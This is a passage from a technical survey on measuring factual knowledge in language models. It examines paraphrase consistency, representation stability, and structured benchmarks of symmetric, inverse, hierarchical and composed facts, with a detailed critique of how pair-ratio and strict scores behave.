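They also report that a model's ordinary accuracy is higher than the share of questions it gets right under every wording and lower than the share it gets right under at least one. The original question is one of the wordings, so this order is guaranteed, and the finding is the size of the gap. In some cases, a model could answer another 30% of the questions correctly under some other wording.

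Faghih and colleagues tried to make this extra knowledge usable by having models reword each question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right, but most of them also attempted more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of the questions and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, so a smaller share of its attempts were correct. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence for the method, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong ones hardly increased.

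Methods that judge whether a model knows an answer can be just as inconsistent. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on multiple-choice questions. One method has the model review its own answer and judge whether it is correct. With Mistral-7B, this method found knowledge gaps about equally well before and after small changes to the prompt. But when the only change was the order of the answer options, just 46% of the questions it flagged as gaps in either version were flagged in both.

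Different methods also disagreed with each other. In one case, two methods gave the same verdict on just 7% of the questions, far below the 50% expected from coin tosses, which suggests that one accepted nearly every question and the other rejected nearly every one. Zhao and colleagues did find very different rejection rates, and some automatically chosen thresholds were as extreme as 0.01 or 0.98. They attribute the inconsistency to the methods rather than the models, but the models contributed to it. Mistral's answers often changed when the options were reordered, even on questions that a method had accepted both times.

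Rewording a question always risks changing its meaning. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) avoid this by leaving the question unchanged and putting a neutral sentence before it. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" precedes a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collect 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and the score is 1 minus the normalized distance between the two sets of answers.

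Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on six benchmarks and ten more models on one of them. They calculated the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% for a score that didn't separate the two. On SimpleQA Verified, it was 82% for the new score, 79% for agreement between repeated answers to the same question, and 77% for agreement across rewordings. Rewording the question did slightly worse than repeating it, which they attribute partly to changes in meaning.

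Stable answers were more often right, but Wu and colleagues found groups of questions on which models were stable and wrong. The score can also miss guessing, because it compares two distributions and not individual answers. A model that guessed at random among ten cities, with or without the extra sentence, would produce two similar distributions and score well.

### Stability inside the model

Agreement between answers might reflect something steadier inside the model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested this with EpiStableBench, which has 2,592 facts and 1,819 maths problems. Each item comes in its original form and in versions that change the wording, the format, the surrounding context or the language. For 16 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they measured how far an item's internal representation moves between versions:

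1. Record the model's internal state just before it begins its answer.
2. Average these states over all the versions of the same kind, such as all the translations.
3. Remove the part of the movement that is common to all items, since every question changes in a similar way when it is translated.
4. Divide the distance that remains by the typical distance between two different items in the same group, such as two facts with the same relation.

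The stability score is 1/(1 + d), where d is the result averaged over the model's later layers. A score of 0.5 means that changing an item's presentation moved it as far as the typical distance between two different items. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on facts, and Llama 3 70B had the highest average, 0.64.

The third step removed between 93% and 96% of the squared movement. This fits an earlier finding by Elazar and colleagues that BERT-large's internal states grouped mainly by template and not by subject. Most of the change in these states reflects the question's wording, and the stability score depends on the small remainder.

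Shi and colleagues then took the items that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They held out one kind of change, computed the stability of the model's internal state from the others, and checked whether the model was still right under the held-out change. Qwen2.5-7B was still right on 83.8% of stable items and 66.3% of unstable ones, so a single right answer is more likely to hold up if the internal state behind it is stable.

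This correlation doesn't prove that stability causes right answers. Frequent appearance in the training text, in many phrasings and languages, could make both a fact's representation stable and its answer reliable. In another experiment, the testers replaced a late internal state with the state from the original form of the same question. This restored the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different question about the same relation. These states therefore affect the answer, but the experiment didn't test the effect of stability because it changed only their content.

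Shi and colleagues point out that a stable representation can support a wrong answer, so stability does not show that an answer is true. Their comparison starts with correct answers only. Across models, stability and accuracy can move in opposite directions. From the 14-billion to the 32-billion version of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1%, while average stability fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

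Information from inside the model also added little to predictions based on its outputs. Shi and colleagues predicted which answers would fail under new conditions and measured the chance that a failure would get a higher risk score than a success. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was 71.5% using output features alone, 71.7% with the stability score added, and 73.3% when they also included a measure of whether facts with the same relation keep their positions relative to one another.

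## Metrics for symmetric, inverse, hierarchical and chained facts

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues scored language models on different but related triples, rather than on rewordings of the same one. Examples are a marriage stated from both sides, or the steps from a person's birthplace to a country. They argue that testing triples separately can't show whether a language model could replace a knowledge graph, which supports reasoning from one fact to the next. They introduced nine benchmarks with their own scores and applied them to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-3, GPT-4 and T5, a Google model that can fill a blank with several words.

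### Nine benchmarks from one set of triples

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues took their facts from T-REx, which also supplied most of LAMA. They looked for groups of triples that fit a pattern, such as a triple and the same triple with subject and object swapped for symmetry, or two triples and a third that follows from them for composition. The examples below use the invented family from earlier.

| Benchmark | What one example might contain | Score |
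| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetry | Nora is a sibling of Emil; Emil is a sibling of Nora | Pair ratio |
| Inverse relations | Ruth is a parent of Nora; Nora is a child of Ruth | Pair ratio |
| Paths | Nora was born in Graz; Graz is in Austria | Pair ratio |
| Ambiguous names | One fact about each of two people called Nora | Pair ratio |
| Asymmetry | Ruth is a parent of Nora; the reverse is false | Forward right and reverse not right |
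| Hierarchy | Graz is in Styria; Styria is in Austria; so Graz is in Austria | Conclusion right, given both premises |
| Composition | Nora was born in Graz; Graz is in Austria; so Nora was born in Austria | Conclusion right, given both premises |
| Entities | All the triples about Nora | Mean share right |
| Bias | A single fact from a set that targets social bias | Accuracy |

The testers turned each triple into a cloze prompt, such as "Michelle Obama is married to ___", and paraphrased it. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on every paraphrase, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 on only ten random ones, because wording affected those two much less. For each triple, they kept the best prediction over all the paraphrases, so a model shouldn't lose credit for a fact because of one awkward template if it can produce the fact with another.

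The test format differed between models, though. BERT and RoBERTa fill one token per blank, so "Barack Obama" gets two blanks, and the score is the average over the two tokens. The number of blanks shows how long the answer is, and a model that gets only "Obama" right receives half the score. GPT-3 and GPT-4 got a single blank and an instruction to replace it with the most probable words.

### The pair ratio

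Let h(t) be 1 if the model's final prediction for triple t is right and 0 if it is wrong. (BERT's half marks complicate this slightly.) Each example in four of the benchmarks is a pair of triples, t₁ and t₂, and the score is

$$\text{pair ratio} = \frac{\sum h(t_1)\,h(t_2)}{\sum \max(h(t_1),\,h(t_2))}$$

The numerator is the number of pairs with both answers right, and the denominator is the number with at least one right. If a model names Emil as Nora's sibling and Nora as Emil's, the pair adds 1 to both. If it gets only one right, the pair adds 1 to the denominator alone. If it gets neither right, the pair isn't counted.

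Suppose a model gets both answers right for three of ten sibling pairs, one answer right for five pairs, and neither right for two. The pair ratio leaves out the two pairs with no right answers, so it is 3/8, or 37.5%. The both-right rate includes all ten pairs, so it is 30%. P@1 is 11/20, or 55%, because 11 of the 20 separate answers are right.

In the earlier sibling example, Model A has a pair ratio of 100% and Model B has 0%, although both have a P@1 of 50%.

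For symmetric and inverse relations, each triple in a pair implies the other, so a model that gets only one right has missed a direct consequence of a fact it got right. The links of a path don't imply each other. For example, knowing that Nora was born in Graz isn't enough to work out which country Graz is in, so the pair ratio only measures how often the model gets both links right. The same is true of facts about two things that share a name, where the difficulty is keeping the two apart.

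### Asymmetry, hierarchy and composition

In an asymmetric relation, the reverse of a true triple is false. Ruth is Nora's parent, so Nora can't be Ruth's. If t is the true triple and t′ its reverse, an example earns the mark

$$h(t)\,\bigl(1-h(t')\bigr)$$

Here h(t′) is 1 if the model produces the false reverse. A model that completes "Ruth is a parent of ___" with "Nora" and "Nora is a parent of ___" with "Emil" gets credit, because the second answer isn't "Ruth". It would get no credit if it completed the second sentence with "Ruth" or got the first one wrong.

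For hierarchy and composition, each example has two premises, t₁ and t₂, and a conclusion t₃. The score is the share of examples with both premises right in which the conclusion is right too:

$$\frac{\sum h(t_1)\,h(t_2)\,h(t_3)}{\sum h(t_1)\,h(t_2)}$$

Here is a small composition test on four invented people:

| Person | City of birth | Country of that city | Country of birth | Included in the score? |
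| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora | right | right | right | Yes, as a success |
| Emil | right | right | wrong | Yes, as a failure |
| Ruth | wrong | right | right | No |
| Paul | right | wrong | wrong | No |

The model gets 8 of the 12 answers right, a P@1 of 67%, but its composition score is 50%, based on Nora and Emil alone. Ruth's country of birth is right but adds nothing to that score, because the model got the city wrong. The metric is close to the strict definition of knowledge, but it tests only one chosen consequence per example.

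### Two benchmarks that don't test links

The entity score is the average, over all entities, of the share of each entity's triples that the model gets right:

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{1}{|T_e|}\sum_{t \in T_e} h(t)$$

E is the set of entities and Tₑ is the set of triples about entity e. If the model gets two of Nora's three triples right, her share is 67%. An entity with three triples counts as much as one with thirty, much as small and large relations count equally in LAMA. The bias set uses plain accuracy.

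Neither formula multiplies one mark by another, so neither measures whether the answers are consistent with each other. If the model misses one of Nora's three facts, her share is 67% regardless of which fact it misses or whether the wrong answer contradicts the other two. The entity score does show whether a model knows some subjects better than others, which a pooled P@1 does not.

### Where GPT-4 led and where it didn't

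Mruthyunjaya and colleagues call their scores Metric@k, where k means the same as in P@k. The table gives the main results at k = 1.

| Benchmark | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Symmetry, asymmetry, hierarchy, composition, entities, bias | Larger models generally did better |
| Inverse relations | BERT 18.1%, GPT-4 15.3% |
| Paths | BERT and GPT-3 both beat GPT-4 |
| Ambiguous names | RoBERTa 52.6%, GPT-4 6.0% |
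| Average over the benchmarks | GPT-4 23.8% |

GPT-4's scores ranged from 6% on ambiguous names to 54% on its best benchmark. The paper contrasts GPT-4's average with the 64% that the best GPT models had reached on LAMA. The LAMA figure comes from different facts and a different kind of score, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder the links between facts make the task.

GPT-4's loss to BERT on inverse facts is the more surprising of its two losses with reported figures, because GPT-4 had learned far more facts. BERT led by less than three points, and no other model beat GPT-4 there. GPT-4 also matched or beat the smaller models on most of the common relation patterns when the testers examined each one separately, and it was the best at identifying a mother's children. Every model did well on some relations and failed completely on others. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues suggest this may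 be because some patterns rarely occur in text. GPT-4 trailed by much more on ambiguous names, where they suggest that large models tend to give confident false answers when a question is uncertain.

Accepting lower-ranked answers changed the order of the models other than GPT-4. The testers report only GPT-4's top answer because asking for its 20 best made little difference to its predictions. BERT beat GPT-3 on symmetry when the top three or five answers counted, while GPT-3 moved ahead of BERT on inverse relations. RoBERTa gained the most, by 68% on hierarchy and 43% on composition according to the paper, and overtook GPT-3 on both.

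Mruthyunjaya and colleagues take RoBERTa's gains as a sign that it grasped these patterns well but lacked the facts. For places, the explanation may be simpler. If a model's top five answers to every question about Graz include both "Styria" and "Austria", it can get the premise and the conclusion right without having related Styria to Austria.

### The comparison behind the paper's conclusion

The argument against scoring facts separately is based on the denominators of the new metrics, which the paper calls partial scores. For a pair ratio, the partial score reflects how often the model gets at least one of the two facts right. For hierarchy and composition, it reflects how often the model gets both premises right. Partial scores depend on how many individual facts the model can produce and don't require the related answer or the conclusion to be right.

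GPT-4 clearly beat every other model on the partial scores, but on the full metrics it fell behind BERT on inverse relations and RoBERTa on ambiguous names. The two kinds of score were only weakly correlated. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues conclude that scoring triples in isolation overestimates how well models capture the structure of a knowledge graph. They also reject the idea that a larger model is better in every respect.

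They considered whether GPT-4's successes could come from memorizing facts about famous things. They used T-REx to compare the popularity of the entities in all the examples with that of the entities in the examples GPT-4 got completely right. The two distributions were nearly the same, except that GPT-4 rarely succeeded below a minimum level of popularity and had some trouble with the most popular entities. They inferred that GPT-4's success came partly from understanding the patterns. That doesn't follow, because a model can memorize both directions of a fact about someone only moderately well known. Popularity in T-REx is also only a rough guide to how often the training text mentions an entity.

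### Newer models on similar tests

All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have rerun the nine benchmarks on models from 2025 or 2026. Several later studies test the same patterns in other ways, so they can indicate which difficulties remain but can't update the table.

The closest evidence for symmetry is GPTKB v1.5, a collection of triples that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. The share of its triples that have a mirror image can be converted into something like a pair ratio. If 23 of every 100 sibling triples have one, those 23 form 11.5 complete pairs, and the other 77 each belong to an incomplete pair. The ratio is 11.5/88.5, or about 13%. For spouses it is about 9%, and in the first GPTKB, by Hu and colleagues, it was about 1%. These figures count both true and false statements and treat omissions as misses.

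The same collection shows the risk of identifying symmetric relations from the data alone. Ghosh and colleagues found 4,841 relations in it with at least one mirrored pair, but many relations can contain such a pair by mistake. "Founder" looked symmetric because the software that cleaned the collection had merged it with "founder of". A test that treated every relation on that list as symmetric would penalize a model for correctly denying that a company founded the person who started it.

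In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested inverse relations in five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each of the 5,457 items, the model is given a sentence, such as one about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and must identify the relation from one person to the other. The options are a relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation. Because the sentence is supplied, the task doesn't test recall. The score is an F-score averaged over relations, so rare relations count as much as common ones.

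On one of the two datasets, Llama scored 25% in one direction and 67% in the other, while Qwen2.5 scored 1% and 3%. Random choices among three options would score about 33%, so Qwen2.5's answers can't simply have been random. One possible cause is that "the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr" is ambiguous. The expected answer is "child", since Aage is Niels's child. But under the definition that some prompts supplied, the child is the object of the triple, which would make "father" the right answer. A model that reads the question as a triple would fail in both directions even if it understood the sentence. This may not be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5's scores rose to 25% and 70% when the prompts included the definitions. Still, the experiment is only weak evidence that models confuse parents with children.

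With the definitions included, Qwen2.5's score fell from 70% to 14% when the testers replaced most of the real names with invented ones, and to 53% when they used letters instead. A model that relied only on the sentence wouldn't need to recognize the people in it.

The 2023 benchmark doesn't test whether general rules about a category carry over to its members. Uceda Sosa, Chang and colleagues test this in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, using questions generated from the hierarchies in a knowledge graph. For instance, a rule that applies to all surgeons must also apply to cardiac surgeons.

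Sahu and colleagues use a metric closely related to the entity score. GPT-3.5 had a perfect score on most T-REx entities, but it only had to accept true statements, which is much easier than supplying the missing object.

### Both steps right and the answer wrong

Composition has the most evidence from newer models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures how often a model gets the combined question wrong after getting each step right. For example, a model may correctly name the country a park is in and that country's capital, but fail when asked in a single question for the capital of the park's country. The composition score equals 100% minus this failure rate.

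| Model | Combined answer wrong, given both steps right | Implied composition score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 1B | 72% | 28% |
| Llama 3 405B | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 69% |

The figures combine four tasks with 100 examples each. Only two use facts about the world, one linking parks to capitals and the other linking books to their authors' birth years. The others are arithmetic and finding the Spanish for a word's opposite, so the table isn't a direct continuation of the 2023 results. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which can work through the steps in writing before they answer, and each did better than the ordinary model from the same company. Larger models did better up to a point, but Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion.

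Across a wider set of 18 tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model failed between 20% and 100% of the combined questions whose steps it had answered correctly. How often it answered all the steps of a task correctly was uncorrelated with how often it also got the combination right.

A correct combined answer doesn't show that the model went through the intermediate steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick translated the model's intermediate states into words, layer by layer. When the model gave the Spanish antonym of an English word, the English antonym usually appeared in an earlier layer. But when it gave the correct birth year for a film's director, there was no visible trace of the director. The method could have missed a director whom the model represents in some other form, but the model may also have learned some film-and-year pairs directly. The composition score counts a correct answer as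 a success whether or not the model went through the steps.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as knowing the premises. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues accept a premise if the best prediction over its paraphrases is right. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) counts a wrong combined answer as a failure to combine facts only if the model answers each part correctly as a separate question and answers consistently under every paraphrase. Adding the consistency requirement to the separate questions removed between 15% and 44% of the cases and lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, so some apparent reasoning failures come from unreliable knowledge of the individual facts.

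Most of the failures remained under the stricter check. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave stable answers to about 88% to 90% of the questions about single facts. On questions that combined two facts, such as which of two inventions came first, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of 19. These samples are small, but the difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is unlikely to be chance. Every model tested failed more than half the time on questions that needed four or five facts. When the models could reason in writing, failures fell to between a third and a fifth of their former level, so they could then use most of the facts.

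In another experiment, the testers put all the necessary facts about invented people and places in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered every separate question correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and it got the combined question wrong in most of those 36. The paper gives the failure rate as 89%, but its figures for the individual tasks add up to 28 failures, or 78%. Failure to recall the facts can't explain these errors.

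Larger models have improved at chaining facts, even without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. Greenblatt chose facts that models were likely to know but didn't restrict the score to questions where the model got both steps right separately, so some errors may come from missing facts.

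The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4 scored 17%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, so the gain presumably comes from the extra computation that a longer prompt allows. A test that requires an immediate answer can therefore understate how well a model can combine the facts it has. Gemini 3 Pro still got only 34% of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

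## What the structured scores reward

RoBERTa scores 52.6% on ambiguous names, almost nine times GPT-4's 6.0%, although GPT-4 gets far more facts right. Both scores are pair ratios. The pair ratio leaves some pairs out of the count, and a model that gets very few facts right can score well on it.

### Pairs with no right answer

For a single pair of questions, the pair ratio is 1 if both answers are right and 0 if only one is. If both are wrong, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues define the score per pair and average it over the benchmark, so they had to either count these pairs as zero or leave them out.

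The results suggest that the scores leave out pairs with no right answer. RoBERTa's score on ambiguous names falls from 52.6% when only its top answer counts to 46.2% for its top three and 38.1% for its top five. Accepting more answers can't make a right answer wrong, so the number of pairs with both answers right can't fall. The score can fall only if the denominator grows, as pairs that had no right answer gain one. RoBERTa's half marks for two-token names complicate this argument, but T5 has no half marks, and its symmetry score also drops, from 8.3% for the top answer to 4.0% for the top three.

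Here is how two invented models would score on 1,000 pairs:

| | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with both answers right | 10 | 600 |
| Pairs with one answer right | 0 | 300 |
| Pairs with neither answer right | 990 | 100 |
| P@1 | 1% | 75% |
| Pair ratio | 100% | 67% |

Model C answers 20 of 2,000 questions correctly and has a perfect pair ratio. If it learned only one fact from each of ten more pairs, its ratio would halve.

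Biologists call this ratio the Jaccard coefficient. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) uses it to compare where two species of bird live in Vanuatu, dividing the number of islands with both species by the number with at least one. An island with neither provides little evidence about whether the two birds live together, so leaving it out is reasonable. Leaving out questions that a model can't answer is less reasonable when the aim is to find out whether the model could replace a knowledge graph.

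### What unrelated answers would score

Suppose that a model's success on one question of a pair has nothing to do with its success on the other. If its accuracy is p on the first and q on the second, it gets both right in pq of the pairs and at least one right in p + q − pq. Chung and colleagues prove that the expected ratio is then

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

When the two accuracies are equal, this simplifies to

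$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

| Accuracy on each question | Both right | At least one right | Pair ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 36% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 33% |
| 80% | 64% | 96% | 67% |

Even when the two answers in a pair are independent, the ratio rises sixfold as accuracy goes from 20% to 80%. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues divide by the number of pairs with at least one right answer to measure the grasp of symmetry alone, but the result still partly measures accuracy.

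A symmetry score means little without the model's accuracy on the separate questions in the same pairs. GPT-4 scored 38.2%, which is what unrelated answers would produce at an accuracy of 55%. If its accuracy was lower than that, the score is evidence that its answers in the two directions are linked; if it was higher, the two answers were both right less often than chance would predict.

Hierarchy and composition scores need a different baseline. If a model's success on the conclusion doesn't depend on whether it gets the premises right, its composition score equals its ordinary accuracy on conclusions. In the earlier test of four invented people, the model got the country of birth right for one of the two people for whom it had both premises right, and for one of the other two, so it did no better when it had both premises.

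A gap between the two groups wouldn't prove inference either. Models are more accurate on facts about famous people, so correct premises and correct conclusions tend to occur together even if the model memorized all three facts separately.

### How few cases may lie behind a score

Leaving pairs out can also make the denominator very small. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues published percentages without counts, but the percentages limit the possible counts. The set of ambiguous names has 750 triples, which should make 375 pairs. If every mark is 0 or 1, the only fractions that round to 52.63% with a denominator of 375 or less are 10/19 and its equivalents, such as 20/38, so the denominator could be as small as 19.

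The method works where the number of facts is known. The bias set has 732 facts and uses plain accuracy, and each of its published scores matches a whole number of correct answers out of 732. For example, GPT-4's 54.10% is 396 out of 732.

The next table gives the smallest counts that fit some of the other scores. These counts are inferred, and the real ones may be larger. Other fractions could also fit RoBERTa's scores because of its half marks.

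| Benchmark | Model | Answers accepted | Score | Smallest count that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous names | RoBERTa | Top 1 | 52.63 | 10 of 19 |
| Ambiguous names | RoBERTa | Top 3 | 46.15 | 12 of 26 |
| Ambiguous names | RoBERTa | Top 5 | 38.10 | 16 of 42 |
| Ambiguous names | GPT-4 | Top 1 | 6.02 | 5 of 83 |
| Hierarchy | GPT-4 | Top 1 | 28.57 | 2 of 7 |
| Hierarchy | GPT-3 | Top 1 | 20.69 | 6 of 29 |
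| Hierarchy | RoBERTa | Top 5 | 68.18 | 15 of 22 |
| Composition | GPT-4 | Top 1 | 20.45 | 9 of 44 |

(For RoBERTa's top three, 6 of 13 would also give 46.15%, but the number of complete pairs can't drop below the ten it had with one answer.)

If the smallest counts are the real ones, RoBERTa got 29 separate questions about ambiguous names right and GPT-4 got 88. RoBERTa's much higher score would then come mostly from having few half-right pairs. RoBERTa may not even have completed more pairs, since GPT-4's score also fits 15 of 249.

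Each pair in the set has a well-known entity and a lesser-known one with the same name, so a model that has learned a lot about famous people is likely to get many pairs half right, and each of these lowers its ratio. That could account for much of GPT-4's poor result, even without the confident false answers the paper uses to explain it.

Small counts also have wide margins of error. *PriorProof* (2026), a paper on measuring how novel a formal proof is, reports 12 out of 19 with a 95% interval from 41% to 81%. The same formula gives 32% to 73% for 10 out of 19, and 8% to 64% for 2 out of 7. RoBERTa's lead over GPT-4 in the pair ratio is too big to be chance even with 19 pairs, but GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 on hierarchy could easily be chance.

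A score of zero can also be ambiguous. BERT's 0.0% on hierarchy could mean that it got every conclusion wrong, or that it never got both premises right, which would have left no conclusions to score.

### Do the questions test the pattern?

Even with large counts, some of the nine benchmarks would be poor tests of what they are named after.

**Asymmetry.** The paper's example of an asymmetric relation is "date of birth". The forward question is "Nora was born on ___". The reverse is something like "3 May 1990 was born on ___", and the model passes it unless it answers "Nora". Hardly any model would, so the asymmetry score is effectively P@1 on the forward question. "Parent of" is a fairer test because the reverse question is meaningful, but the model still passes that question with any wrong answer except the one the test checks for.

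The rule for choosing relations can also misclassify them. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues call a relation asymmetric if it has at least 25 triples and at least half of them are asymmetric in the data. In an incomplete graph, the reverse of a triple may be missing because it is false or because nobody recorded it. Only 23% of the sibling triples in GPTKB v1.5 have their reverse in the graph, so if a missing reverse counts as asymmetry, this rule would class "sibling" as asymmetric there.

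The paper says the path score evaluates a model's ability to compose two triples, but each prompt covers only one triple. One path goes from a musician's record label to the label's founder. The second prompt names the label, so a model that got the label wrong can still get the founder right. Testing composition would require asking who founded the label that the musician records for.

**Composition.** This benchmark does include the combined question, but some of its rules have exceptions. In the paper's example, "father" and "spouse" together imply "mother", but a father's spouse may not be the child's mother. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build knowledge bases, calls such patterns soft rules and says that a very similar one, that mothers are married to their children's fathers, "certainly has exceptions".

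*Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) says such a rule is usually graded by its confidence, which is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions in which the conclusion also holds. The composition benchmark can't measure this because Mruthyunjaya and colleagues kept only groups in which T-REx contains all three facts, which excludes cases where the father's spouse is a stepmother. The benchmark therefore gives full marks to a model that always names the father's wife and no marks to one that correctly treats the matter as open.

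In the hierarchy case, the premise is "bread is a subclass of ___", and the conclusion asks for the class one level further up for the same subject. If the two prompts are worded alike, a model that gives one answer per wording can hardly get both right, whatever it knows, because the correct answers differ. If the model may give five answers, both classes can be among them.

The bias set covers gender, religion, sexual orientation and the location of continents, for subjects with at most two links in T-REx. GPT-4 scored best, at 54%, which the paper suggests is due to training for fairness. But the scoring counts a lucky guess about an obscure person's gender as a success and declining to guess as a failure. A first name also often indicates the person's gender.

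### The comparison with LAMA

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues compare GPT-4's average of 23.8% with a score of 64% on LAMA. The 64% comes from *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), where MegatronLM, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored 64.2% on about 29,000 LAMA facts. Elsewhere, Mruthyunjaya and colleagues cite "up to 50%", which is probably BERT-large's 50.6% from the same 2021 paper.

For both scores, the prompt was a short series of vectors placed around the subject instead of a sentence. The researchers kept the model fixed and trained these vectors to bring out the right answers on a separate set of facts. MegatronLM scored 23.1% with LAMA's hand-written templates, so changing the prompts alone raised its score by 41 points, about as much as the gap between 64.2% and GPT-4's average. GPT-4 had ordinary prompts, and its answers could be several words long, while every LAMA answer is a single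 token. GPT-4's average also combines pair ratios, conditional scores and plain accuracies, which have different baselines.

### All or nothing

The both-right rate and its equivalent for larger groups count every group, so they avoid the problem of missing pairs. But they depend even more on accuracy, increasingly so as groups get larger. For instance, a model with 90% accuracy would score 35% on groups of ten unrelated facts because of errors on individual facts, not because it failed to connect them.

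*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) shows this with a real model. Qwen3-32B answered groups of reading questions, choosing the answers for each group from one shared list. The last column below gives accuracy raised to the power of the group size, which is the score we would expect if the answers in a group were unrelated.

| Questions per group | Accuracy | All right | All right if unrelated |
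| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 69.5% | 34.8% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 67.8% | 24.6% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| 6 | 63.9% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

The strict score fell by almost three-quarters, while accuracy fell by less than six points. At every group size, the model scored slightly higher than it would have if its answers were unrelated to one another, so these results don't suggest that larger groups are especially difficult for it.

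Partial credit removes much of this effect. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether models can explain something from a requested point of view, such as the political and economic causes of Rome's fall. Each explanation is a chain of one to three links, and a chain normally counts only if the answer contains every link. For three models, including GPT-5, average coverage of the requested chains fell by 34.4 points when the chains went from one link to three. It fell by 13.6 points when each chain earned credit for the share of its links in the answer.

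About 60% of the apparent decline therefore came from the scoring rule. The models were given the relevant facts, so this experiment doesn't measure memory, but the arithmetic is the same for recalled facts. Kim and Kim also found that models kept adding explanations nobody had asked for, and precision stayed low under both rules, so the scoring rule couldn't explain this fault. Scoring the same answers under both rules can thus separate a real weakness from an effect of the rule.

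The marking rule can greatly change exam scores. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* re-marked students' answers to sets of true-or-false statements under different rules. The average score per set ranged from 0.02, under a rule that penalized guessing, to 0.96.

Strict scoring is appropriate when a user needs every fact to be right. If someone traces a family back five generations, one wrong parent puts all the earlier ancestors in the wrong family, so four right links out of five are worth little. Partial credit describes the model's usefulness well for someone who needs only one fact, such as where Nora was born.

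Strict scoring also catches models that ignore the detail that decides the answer. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of nearly identical cases with different correct answers. In one pair, a product's price plus shipping must stay below 500.84 Swedish kronor. The shipping fee is 24.03 in one case and 24.05 in the other, which puts the total 0.01 kronor below the limit or 0.01 above it. A model that ignores the fee and answers "yes" to both would get 50% with partial credit, but gets zero with strict scoring.

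Two models in that study were 2.6 points apart on ordinary public tests, but one got 70.1% of the groups completely right and the other 44.2%. Random guessing would get about 16%. The public tests contain different questions, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the larger gap. Strict scoring can also hide a model's ability to tell two cases apart if the model puts the cutoff between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. This often happened with one model, which gave the "yes" case a higher probability than the "no" case in 92.3% of the two-case groups but answered both correctly in only 74.1%.

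People who test AI agents often defend strict scores by pointing to the harm a single failure can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and puts its chance of eight successes in a row at 2.2%. That figure is the chance that eight trials picked from those ten, without repeats, are all successes. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 17%. The formula is right on average over many sets of trials, but its estimates are very unstable with only ten trials. A ninth success would have raised this one to 20%. The argument for strict scores still holds, but they need more data than averages do.

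### Four numbers for every set of pairs

No single score covers all of this, but four together come close:

1. the accuracy on single questions, separately for each side if the two differ;
2. the both-right rate, over all pairs;
3. the pair ratio, with the two counts behind it;
4. the excess over independence, which is the both-right rate minus pq.

Here they are for Models C and D and two more invented models, each with 1,000 pairs and equal accuracy on both sides:

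| Model | Single accuracy | Both-right rate | Pair ratio | Both right if unrelated | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 1% | 1% | 100% (10 of 10) | 0.01% | +1.0 points |
| D | 75% | 60% | 67% (600 of 900) | 56.3% | +3.8 points |
| E | 80% | 64% | 67% (640 of 960) | 64% | 0 |
| F | 50% | 40% | 67% (400 of 600) | 25% | +15 points |

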